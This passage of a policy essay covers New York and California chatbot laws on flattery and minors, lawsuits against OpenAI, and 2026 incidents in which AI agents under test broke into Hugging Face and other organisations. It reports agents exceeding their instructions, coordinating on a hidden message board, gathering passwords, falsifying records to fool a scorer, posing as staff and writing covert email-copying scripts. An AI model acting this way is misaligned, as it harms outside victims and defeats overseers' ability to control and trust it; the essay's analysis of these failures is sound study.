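Governments can combine several restrictions. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025, would have required a guardian's consent before a child used AI for emotional companionship, a reminder to pause after two hours, and a human to take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide.

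### New York's twelve barred features

New York already had a law on AI companions. According to The Indian Express, it has required companies since November 2025 to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Companies must also have a way to detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts.

The new law, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers far more chatbots. It applies to any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which describes ChatGPT and Claude as well as companion apps. The law exempts systems that a business uses internally. It also exempts chatbots that a company offers only for customer service, research, efficiency or technical help, as long as they cannot discuss anything else.

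The table lists the twelve barred features. The right-hand column is an assessment of how far a company could prevent each one with software outside the model, such as a filter, and is not part of the law.

| Barred feature | Could software outside the model prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Suggests that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | Partly |
| Claims or implies a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | Partly |
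| Presents something as the chatbot's own opinion, or makes an emotional appeal | Hardly |
| Flatters the user or is sycophantic | Hardly |
| Raises the user's emotions beyond what a direct answer needs | Partly |
| Uses health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | Yes |
| Deceives minors about being a machine without feelings | Partly |
| Simulates companionship in other ways that the attorney general bans by regulation | Depends on the regulation |
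| Promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or illegal or abusive use of drugs or alcohol | Partly |
| Encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help | Partly |
| Puts keeping the user engaged ahead of the safety guardrails | Hardly |
| Produces or facilitates sexually explicit material | Mostly |

A company may offer these features to a New Yorker only after using an approved method to determine that the person isn't a minor. An adult who refuses the age check therefore gets the same restricted chatbot as a child. Until the state's detailed rules on age checks apply, the company can take a user's word that she is under 18 but not that she is over 18. It must offer more than one method, including one that either works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. After the check, it must delete the information it collected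 unless another law requires the company to keep it.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, make a company give up its profits from violations, and have algorithms destroyed if the company trained them on unlawfully obtained data. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) notes that families get no express right to sue. An earlier draft let families sue and seek punitive damages, and Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* opposed that draft partly for this reason.

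### What a ban on flattery requires

A company can comply with some restrictions on chatbots without knowing what the model will say next. It can enforce an age limit by closing underage users' accounts, follow a ban on AI therapy by not offering therapy, and meet a limit on memory by not passing stored information to the model.

New York's ban on flattery is different because it applies "at any point" in a conversation. Suppose a fourteen-year-old spends an evening showing a chatbot her poems and asking whether each is the best yet. To obey the law, the company needs a chatbot that won't flatter her in the first minute or the ninetieth, and it needs to be confident of this before she starts. Alignment researchers study how to get a model to reliably do what its developer intends. Training can make a model sycophantic even when its developer doesn't want that, so the ban gives the company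 a reason to fix the problem but doesn't provide a method.

Pulipaka and colleagues designed conversations to provoke flattery from chatbots, and some flattery remained even after they told the models to put accuracy first. Flattery may be much rarer in ordinary use, but even a low rate produces many failures when a product has many users.

Suppose that 100,000 teenagers in New York each get 600 replies a month, or about 20 a day. If a share *p* of replies is flattering, and each reply is independent of the others, the chance that a teenager gets at least one flattering reply in a month is:

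1 − (1 − *p*)^600

| Share of replies that flatter | Teenagers flattered at least once a month | Flattering replies a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99,800 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 45,100 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,800 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 600 | 600 |
| 1 in a million | 60 | 60 |

Real failures would probably cluster in long conversations, so fewer teenagers would be flattered, but some would be flattered many times. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If each flattering reply counted as one, a chatbot that failed once in a million replies could cost its company up to $1.5 million a month.

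A court might not read the law so strictly. The law bars "design features" that generate flattery, and a company could argue that one excessively flattering reply in a million is an error rather than a design feature. The law also doesn't define flattery. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If the girl has written a good poem, telling her so is honest feedback, and the attorney general is unlikely to sue over a compliment. But even under a lenient reading, companies and courts would have to decide how much flattery is too much, and how far a company can reduce it depends on what researchers have learned.

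A company could also leave the model alone and have a second model screen its replies. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences outside the model, so they would have good reason to recommend this. Screening works fairly well for sexually explicit material because the wording usually identifies it, but flattery is harder to detect. "This is your best poem yet" is flattery only if it's untrue, so the second model has to judge the poems, and it may be sycophantic too. Filters can still reduce the rate of failure, and a company that uses one needs much less control over the underlying model. But someone has to find out how often the filter and the model fail together, which is close to the work alignment researchers already do.

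Small companies have even less control. Many companion apps run on a model that another company trained. The law makes the app's operator responsible for what the chatbot tells a child, but the operator may be able to change only the standing instructions and the filters. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) describes New York's 2026 session as a shift from regulating AI developers to regulating how AI is used. The two are hard to separate in the case of flattery, because how well an operator can comply depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

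This is an argument for one part of alignment research. To stop a chatbot from flattering children, companies have to make it behave reliably in conversations they can test and read, but they don't have to detect a system that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power. Someone could fund the first kind of research generously and still think the second is a waste of money.

### How strictly a law is worded

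How much control a company needs depends a great deal on a few words in the statute.

| Wording | Where it appears | What the company has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| "At any point" | New York's S9051B | No barred feature anywhere in a conversation |
| "Foreseeably capable" | California's AB 1064, vetoed in 2025 | A chatbot that couldn't foreseeably do the harm |
| "Reasonable measures" | California's Adam's Law | A reasonable effort to prevent the harm |
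| "Knowingly" permitting | New York's S7263A, still pending | No harm that the company knows about and allows |

California developed the current wording of its chatbot law in stages. Its 2025 law, SB 243, required companies to tell children that they were talking to AI, remind them to take breaks, and prevent sexually explicit material, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). SB 243 also required every companion chatbot to have a protocol for suicidal users.

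Another bill that year, the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), would have gone much further by banning companies from giving children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of, for example, encouraging self-harm. A company can't show that a language model is incapable of producing a given sentence, so on a strict reading of the bill, companies could have complied only by shutting children out. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared that it would amount to a ban on children using companion chatbots.

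Adam's Law, which he signed in September 2026, requires less. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest in a child, or using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". A chatbot can still compliment the girl on her good poem. If it flatters her excessively, the company may still have obeyed the law, provided that it took reasonable measures to prevent this.

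What counts as reasonable under California's law can change as new methods are invented. Once researchers publish a cheap way to halve sycophancy, a company that ignores it will find its conduct harder to defend. Alignment research could therefore make the law more demanding even if the legislature doesn't amend it.

Laws can also restrict a chatbot's purpose by regulating either how it is sold or what it says. Illinois bans the sale of AI therapy, but a teenager can ask a general chatbot to be his therapist even if no company sold it as one. To cover such cases, California also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless it is a regulated medical device. This rule limits what the chatbot may say, so the company again needs some control over the model.

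Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children, explain how it measured them, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must also submit to independent audits. From 2028 the attorney general will publish an annual report on the audits, but the audit reports will stay confidential. If such audits had been required before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, an auditor could have asked OpenAI why it had no release test for sycophancy.

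However, the assessment has a gap for unusually vulnerable children. Its definition of psychological harm covers severe and foreseeable harm "to a reasonable child", and a depressed fourteen-year-old who believes a chatbot loves him may be more vulnerable than the child a court has in mind. The law also deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, but most of their replacements start on 1 July 2027. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so unless another provision delays the deletion, the old duties could lapse for six months.

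OpenAI supported the bill. In a letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the company said the bill built on measures it had already put into its products. This suggests that large companies can comply, but that the law may not make them change much.

### Withdrawing the chatbot

Critics of alignment research respond that a company that can't stop its chatbot from flattering or endangering children shouldn't offer them one, just as a toy company isn't allowed to sell a dangerous toy while it waits for better research on plastics. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill in the Assembly, said that companies unable to make chatbots safe for children "should not make them available to children", according to Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors*, an automated summary of the debate.

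This is a good answer for companion chatbots. A fourteen-year-old has no pressing need for an artificial girlfriend, and the company chose to sell one. The answer also makes New York's ban enforceable, because a company can always comply by withdrawing. But if companies do withdraw, the ban on flattery works as an age limit, and its benefits depend on whether age checks keep children out and on what those children lose.

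Teenagers would lose more if companies withdrew general-purpose chatbots, or AI tutors like the one that helped Kestin and colleagues' physics students. New York exempts chatbots that give technical or research help, but only if they are "unable to respond" on other topics. An AI mathematics tutor may not qualify if a student can get it to talk about his parents' divorce, and making sure he can't is another problem of controlling a model.

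Withdrawing chatbots from minors also does not protect adults such as Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29. A legislature could forbid chatbots to flatter users of any age, but withdrawing the product would then mean taking it away from everyone, including people who use it only for recipes. Few critics want that, and if adults keep access, the remedy for them has to be a better-behaved chatbot, different features, or more help from other people.

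### Evidence on whether restrictions work

The New York and California laws have barely begun to change anything, so nobody has measured how well they work. If companies follow each state's rules only in that state, researchers could compare teenagers in New York and California during the first half of 2027, when New York's bans apply but most of California's new duties don't. They would need data from the companies. Suicides would be too rare to give a clear answer, but researchers might still detect a change in loneliness, dependence or time spent chatting.

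Age checks on pornography sites give some idea of how people evade restrictions. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compared Google searches in American states that introduced such checks with searches in states that didn't. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48% and searches for software that hides a user's location rose by 24%. The searches don't reveal anyone's age, and many of the people looking for a way round the checks were probably adults. But the results suggest that a restriction can greatly reduce the use of one company's product while reducing the activity as a whole much less.

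Children could evade the chatbot rules in several ways. California relies mainly on an age signal from the user's operating system or app store, which depends on the age somebody entered when setting up the device. A child who inherits her father's tablet may count as an adult. The two-hour daily limit applies separately to each company's chatbots, so a child who reaches it with one company can switch to another. New York's checks should be harder to fool, but its law protects only users a company actually knows to be minors, and Legal 500 suggests that a company deceived despite using a compliant check may have a defence. People who run a model on their own computers avoid all these checks.

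Time limits might still help the children who most need them. Judging by OpenAI's figure for average use, most teenagers would never reach two hours a day on ChatGPT. The few who do are closer to the heavy users that psychiatrists worry about. A default limit would apply to them even if their parents hadn't noticed how much they use it.

Some restrictions could make a chatbot less safe. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he wants to die, and on Wednesday, in a new conversation, asks how to tie a strong knot. A chatbot that remembered the first conversation might recognize the danger. New York's law bars it from using information about a minor's mental health from an earlier session, and its text has no exception for emergencies. The same rule would stop it from remembering a girl's nut allergy when she asked for a recipe. California's limit on memory exempts information necessary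 for a child's safety, which seems much wiser. New York's attorney general may be able to soften the rule through regulations, but a company worried about breaking the law might erase everything.

The ban on raising a child's emotions has a similar drawback. When a pupil's essay is unusually bleak, a good teacher asks whether the pupil is all right, but a company afraid of a $25,000 penalty might train its chatbot not to ask.

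### Objections from free speech and privacy

Companies have challenged similar restrictions on social media in court, often successfully. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued New York on 13 November 2026 over a law requiring warning labels on social media, according to The Straits Times' *New York sued over law requiring social media ‘warning label’*. NetChoice argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to deliver the state's message. A federal judge blocked a comparable Colorado law in November 2025, and Colorado has appealed.

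NetChoice's case against Arkansas is more relevant to flattery. Arkansas barred platforms from using designs they should have known would cause an addiction, an eating disorder or suicide. According to ABC News' *Tech industry group sues Arkansas over new social media laws*, NetChoice argued that the rule was unconstitutionally vague and asked whether it would ban the song "Because I Got High". A company could raise the same objection to a law that banned flattery without defining it.

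Chatbots may not get the same protection as social media, where people post the material. In May 2025 the federal judge in the Setzer family's case declined to hold, at that stage, that Character.AI's output was speech. The Supreme Court ruled the following month that Texas could require age checks on websites with a large amount of sexual material. That ruling should help New York defend its ban on explicit content. It offers less support for the ban on opinions. That ban would prevent a chatbot from telling a 17-year-old which of two novels it thinks is better, and a court might reasonably ask what harm this prevents.

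Adults can object that they must prove their age before a chatbot may offer them an opinion or recall what they told it yesterday. Frieth (2026), in *New York Will Force Unskippable Warnings On Social Media*, complains that the law lets companies offer full features only to people whose age they have checked. This is correct, although the requirement to delete the age-check information limits the risk of a leak. But even a small chance that her identity could leak may be enough to stop a woman from confiding in a chatbot about an abusive husband.

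These objections are much weaker against rules that govern how companies work. An audit or a risk assessment doesn't keep anyone from using a chatbot, and a company can carry one out without learning its users' ages.

### The eight states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI in their state courts. They accuse the company of making ChatGPT agreeable so that people would trust it, and of misleading the public about its safety. They rely on consumer protection laws and argue that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

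Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) contrasts the eight states with the 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. All eight states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections that many rivals lack, and that "no system can be perfect". No court has found the states' allegations to be true.

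The states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT treats young users. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that some also want OpenAI to delete personal information they say it collected unlawfully from minors. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some seek to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. Some of the officials pressing hardest for restrictions on a chatbot are therefore also asking for a limit on AI development that people who fear catastrophe have wanted for years.

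Their complaints also combine the two concerns. RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States Accusing ChatGPT of 'Coaching' Children* (2026) quotes a statement in which Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, says that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT for compulsive use and gave it "a trained tendency toward agreement that overwhelms existing safety guardrails". She is accusing OpenAI of a bad business decision and, if it meant the guardrails to work, of an alignment failure too. Kansas's filing also describes AI agents that hacked into other companies, which no protection for teenage ChatGPT users would have prevented.

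A judge would find the demand about self-improving models much harder to apply than a demand for parental controls. "Aligned with human values" doesn't specify whose values count or how closely a model has to follow them, and researchers have no agreed test for alignment. The order would achieve little if the judge accepted OpenAI's assurances, but if the judge insisted on proof, OpenAI would have to stop the work until somebody discovered how to provide it, much as a company that can't guarantee an end to flattery would have to stop offering its chatbot to children.

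An order would also bind only OpenAI. Levy notes that the safety measures Meta accepted in an $18 billion settlement in August didn't apply to other companies, and that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI is already asking for policies that cover every company. A chatbot rule that covers one company may still protect most of the children who use that company's product, but a similar rule on self-improving AI might only determine which company builds the system first.

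## What AI agents have done without a conversation

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over AI agents that no customer was talking to. OpenAI had been testing them on its own computers when they broke into other organisations' systems. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has ruled on his allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has had the same problem.

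Restrictions on conversation don't apply to agents like these. New York's chatbot law exempts systems that a business uses internally, and an age check is useless when there is no user. The incidents are also relevant to the claim that catastrophe is too speculative, since one argument for that claim was that nothing like the early stages of a catastrophe had happened.

### The attack on Hugging Face

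In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It gave each agent a target program and told it to get in through one particular flaw, working alone on a virtual computer cut off from the internet. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

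Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a place to leave messages for other agents. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, outside organisations that evaluate and study AI systems, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

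The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. But after reading a paper about the test, they concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they got each answer, so they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents then gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI noticed the activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

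Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that Bonta's lawsuit alleges about 17,600 hostile actions and says Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with them. OpenAI describes the private data its agents obtained as limited, though the agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the software it supplies to the public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents*. Neither account describes anyone being hurt. The harm so far is comparable to that of a serious burglary, and the deaths alleged in the chatbot lawsuits are much worse.

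About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. A national ban on chatbots would not have prevented the attack unless it had also put OpenAI out of business.

### Other incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

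A few days later the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, disclosed that during one of its tests an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent then invented several online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, according to *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026).

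Denar's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор* reports an allegation that in June an OpenAI agent got into non-public data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a forensic investigation into whether other government systems were affected. Denar also describes an agent that couldn't find a source for its answer, so it put a file on the internet and planned to cite it.

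In September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) says volunteers soon found more such sites. People believe the agents were OpenAI's.

OpenAI withheld a model that month too. According to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal, it had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. This supports people who expect testing to catch dangerous systems. It is less reassuring that the model still had this fault after OpenAI had spent the two months since the July attack working on it.

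In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI as saying the behaviour may come from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text.

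On 20 October, Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked about 40 agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. The agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the organisation that runs the real test. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that they looked for administrators' passwords and that some posed as Epoch's staff. Epoch gave them a channel for contacting its staff, and in three hours they sent 487 messages through it and tried more than 200 times to reach confidential records. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch couldn't confirm.

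These cases don't show how often agents misbehave. Companies have looked much harder since July, so more disclosures don't necessarily mean more incidents, and nobody outside the companies knows how many agents ran without trouble. Deaths linked to chatbots are hard to interpret because of a similar gap in the data, and also because some people who confide in a chatbot would have killed themselves anyway. By contrast, 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that weekend, and the attack would not have happened if OpenAI hadn't been running them.

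### Carelessness

Newport blames OpenAI. He thinks it took a common tool, which millions of programmers use with little trouble, added dangerous features, removed the restrictions, and ran a great many poorly contained copies. He compares this to sending experimental self-driving cars onto the motorway in the hope that one will finish the course before it crashes. He thinks the cyber mayhem he expects is entirely avoidable.

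OpenAI's account supports much of this. Its agents had set up an earlier message board in May, and an internal team saw some of the activity late that month. In early July the agents' traffic caused an outage. Security staff rebuilt the affected service, unintentionally erasing the messages, and testing resumed. The leaders who handled the outage didn't know that agents had been using the service to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

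OpenAI had also run the tests without protections that its customers get. When it later tested the model with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had tools that read the reasoning its models write out before they act, but it wasn't using them on these tests. It says the current version of those tools would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. That may slightly overstate how well the earlier version would have worked, because OpenAI had since improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation.

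If the hundredfold reduction had applied directly to the July test, about seven agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead of 700. Those seven might never have found one another, but they might still have been enough, because the discovery that made the attack possible came from a single agent.

Carelessness explains how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them for so long, but it doesn't explain as well what they did once they were out. A self-driving car that crashes has failed to steer, whereas these agents rather skilfully pursued something nobody had asked for. OpenAI had told them to use only one particular flaw. Many of them wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, or wrong, but did it anyway.

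Newport's account also has to apply to Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and Trajectory Labs. They may all have been careless, but then carelessness is normal in the field, even among people whose job is to test for danger, and the harm is harder to describe as easily avoidable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

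### A goal pursued past its instructions

Alignment researchers attribute the agents' conduct to reward hacking, in which training teaches a system to pursue the score instead of the work the score is supposed to measure. The boat that circled to hit the same green blocks was also reward hacking, and OpenAI uses that old experiment to illustrate the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI found that complicated cheating became more common during one of the training runs that produced its research model, and that training then reinforced it. Unauthorised communication also increased. OpenAI believes this happened because agents trained to work together on shared tasks kept doing so on tasks they were supposed to do alone. Both findings fit the view that training can instil tendencies developers didn't choose.

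One agent stopped because it shouldn't damage a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and carried on. Like Carlsmith's swindler, the model could describe the right behaviour well but didn't follow it.

The agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the records they examined, and all of them appeared to be small trials. Where the agents gave a reason, it was always to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. This difference is real but small, because people investigating an incident read the same records.

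Other facts fit less well with the idea of a single mind bent on conquest. Some agents read the message board, called the attack unethical and left, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. The group was often disorganized, with agents overwriting one another's work and ignoring requests to wait. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously.

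Several agents gave up their own chance of passing, and sometimes ended their own runs, to find out something useful to the others, although Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts self-preservation. Others did so only under considerable pressure. An agent that does this may care more about the group's success than its own, or may be doing what its peers ask. Either way, the behavior doesn't support the prediction of self-preservation. The prediction that systems will gather access and resources was much more accurate. Agents collected passwords and control of computers, partly because these might be useful to the group.

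Trajectory Labs' experiment is also ambiguous. Its agents had orders never to give up, so arguably they followed their instructions too faithfully. But people told never to give up on a task don't normally take that as permission to break in somewhere to finish it, and Trajectory Labs hadn't asked its agents to do anything like that.

The two readings are compatible. If a dog gets through an open gate and bites a postman, the owner was careless about the gate, and it also matters that the dog bites. But Newport's reading favours rules on isolation, monitoring and outside inspection. On the alignment reading, those safeguards can fail, so developers also need to know how training produces an agent that looks for ways around them.

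It isn't clear how well instructions alone would work. Infosecurity Magazine cites a 2025 METR study in which telling models not to cheat made almost no difference. That result and OpenAI's hundredfold reduction could both be right, because OpenAI changed the surrounding software as well as the instructions and measured a narrower behaviour.

### El Louadi's three absences

In November 2025, El Louadi argued that the case for existential risk depended on three things nobody had observed: AI systems that keep improving themselves, systems with their own strategic awareness, and deadly misalignment that developers can't fix. A year later, part of his list needs revising.

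The events of 2026 count most against El Louadi on strategic awareness. The agents on the message board divided up the work, recruited others and assigned them jobs. They ran experiments to find out how they would be judged and planned ways round it. El Louadi could reply that this was still a statistical program completing a task. He might be right about what it is, but the victims' computers were still compromised. A better reply is that the agents badly misunderstood their situation. They spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist, and systems so wrong about how they are being tested are some way from being able to outwit a government.

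No one has observed sustained self-improvement, but AI systems can now do more of the work. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. GPT-4's time horizon was about three and a half minutes in 2023, GPT-5's was about three and a half hours in August 2025, and that of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos was at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for anything important.

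Other measures rose too, though not always faster than people expected. Early in 2025, security researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that the leading models reached about 80% and that Anthropic later reported 93% for Mythos. These scores suggest steady improvement without a sudden leap. But, as with MMLU, a leap might not show because scores can't exceed 100%. An audit by OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

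ARC-AGI-3 is a set of reasoning puzzles that people can always solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best AI score under the same conditions for every company rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, achieved by GPT-6 Astra. A reader who objected to Newport's post says AI went from almost nothing to a complete solution in that time, but Astra reached 99.9% only with extra software features that OpenAI had designed. Even 62.7% makes Newport's confidence that larger language models are nowhere near enough for superintelligence look rash, though it doesn't prove him wrong.

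The most direct evidence on self-improvement is Anthropic's estimate of the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate, so the figures deserve some suspicion. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of development.

Simple arithmetic shows why a large share of the work need not bring a large gain in speed. If AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does it *k* times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project goes faster by a factor of:

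1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

| Share of the work that AI does | Overall speed if AI works ten times as fast | Overall speed if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The formula assumes that tasks are done one after another and that AI does them as well as people do. On those assumptions, even an infinitely fast Claude leading 26% of Anthropic's research couldn't have doubled the pace of the company's research. This supports El Louadi's case about the present but makes it a weaker guide to the future. Most of the acceleration comes when the last few human tasks disappear, so the absence of an explosion at 26% is weak evidence about what would happen at 99%.

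Those last tasks may be the hardest. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that they had given agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, but one would expect automation to stall between running experiments and producing research that experts accept.

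El Louadi's remaining item, deadly misalignment that nobody can fix, hasn't appeared either. No deaths from the agents' misconduct have been reported, and ordinary protections greatly reduced it. But his claim that catastrophic failures were falling by orders of magnitude every year fits the events of 2026 very badly. Nobody outside OpenAI has established what caused the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the records, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them.

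### What a catastrophe would still require

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the July attack a "significant loss of control" and says something similar could easily happen in financial markets. Hindustan Times reports that a United Nations scientific panel uses the term loss of control for cases where people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI did none of these things for about a week, mostly because it didn't know it needed to, so Russell has a good case by the panel's standard.

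Losing control of AI agents is catastrophic only if the loss lasts. Once people acted in July, they regained control with fairly ordinary measures. Many of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day. Some of them tried their old passwords, which no longer worked, and then waited. OpenAI began halting its tests on 19 July and later locked away the research model. Its account mentions no agent that had copied the model to an outside computer, where OpenAI couldn't have switched it off.

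To threaten humanity, a system would need a goal that outlasted a single test, the ability to hide from people as well as from a scorer for months, computers that nobody could take away from it, and eventually a way to get power, repairs and chips without human help. These agents achieved only a little of this, by breaking into two companies and tampering with records. They could probably have hidden better, since they made no effort to disguise the reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, told Science Focus that newer systems may conceal what they do when an honest report would stop them from reaching their goal.

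AI agents have pursued the wrong goal together and against instructions, so it is no longer reasonable to say that this happens only in thought experiments. This evidence doesn't make extinction likely, and someone can still reasonably think that AI will never permanently escape human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the doubt holds up better, because they expect misalignment to become apparent before anyone trusts a system with important work. This did happen with OpenAI's research model, which OpenAI had never given any important work. But it became apparent because the model broke into another company, a case of what Carlsmith calls "unintentional deployment". Extending trust gradually protects people only if the tests are safe to run, and making them safe gets harder as models become more capable.

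## What would count as evidence for either side

Newport and the alignment researchers agree on most of the facts of the Hugging Face attack but draw different lessons from it. The attack fits both views, as most events do. An observation favours one view over another only if it is more probable when that view is true than when the other is.

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, gives the size of the effect:

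new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the view is true ÷ its probability if the view is false)

If a view has a 10% probability of being true, the odds are 1 to 9. An event that is twice as probable when the view is true as when it is false raises the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. Even a shocking event doesn't change the odds if it is equally probable either way.

### Three illustrations

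The probabilities in these illustrations are guesses, apart from the final column, which follows from the others.

| Illustration | View | Starting probability | Probability of the observation if the view is true | Probability if it is false | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year without a catastrophe | AI will eventually cause a catastrophe | 10% | 95% | 100% | 9.5% |
| An agent does something harmful that nobody authorised | AI will eventually cause a catastrophe | 10% | 80% | 40% | 18% |
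| A strong study finds no effect | Chatbots measurably raise youth suicide | 50% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

A year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence against one, because people who expect a catastrophe don't usually expect it in a particular year. At the same rate, ten such years in a row would lower the probability only to about 6%.

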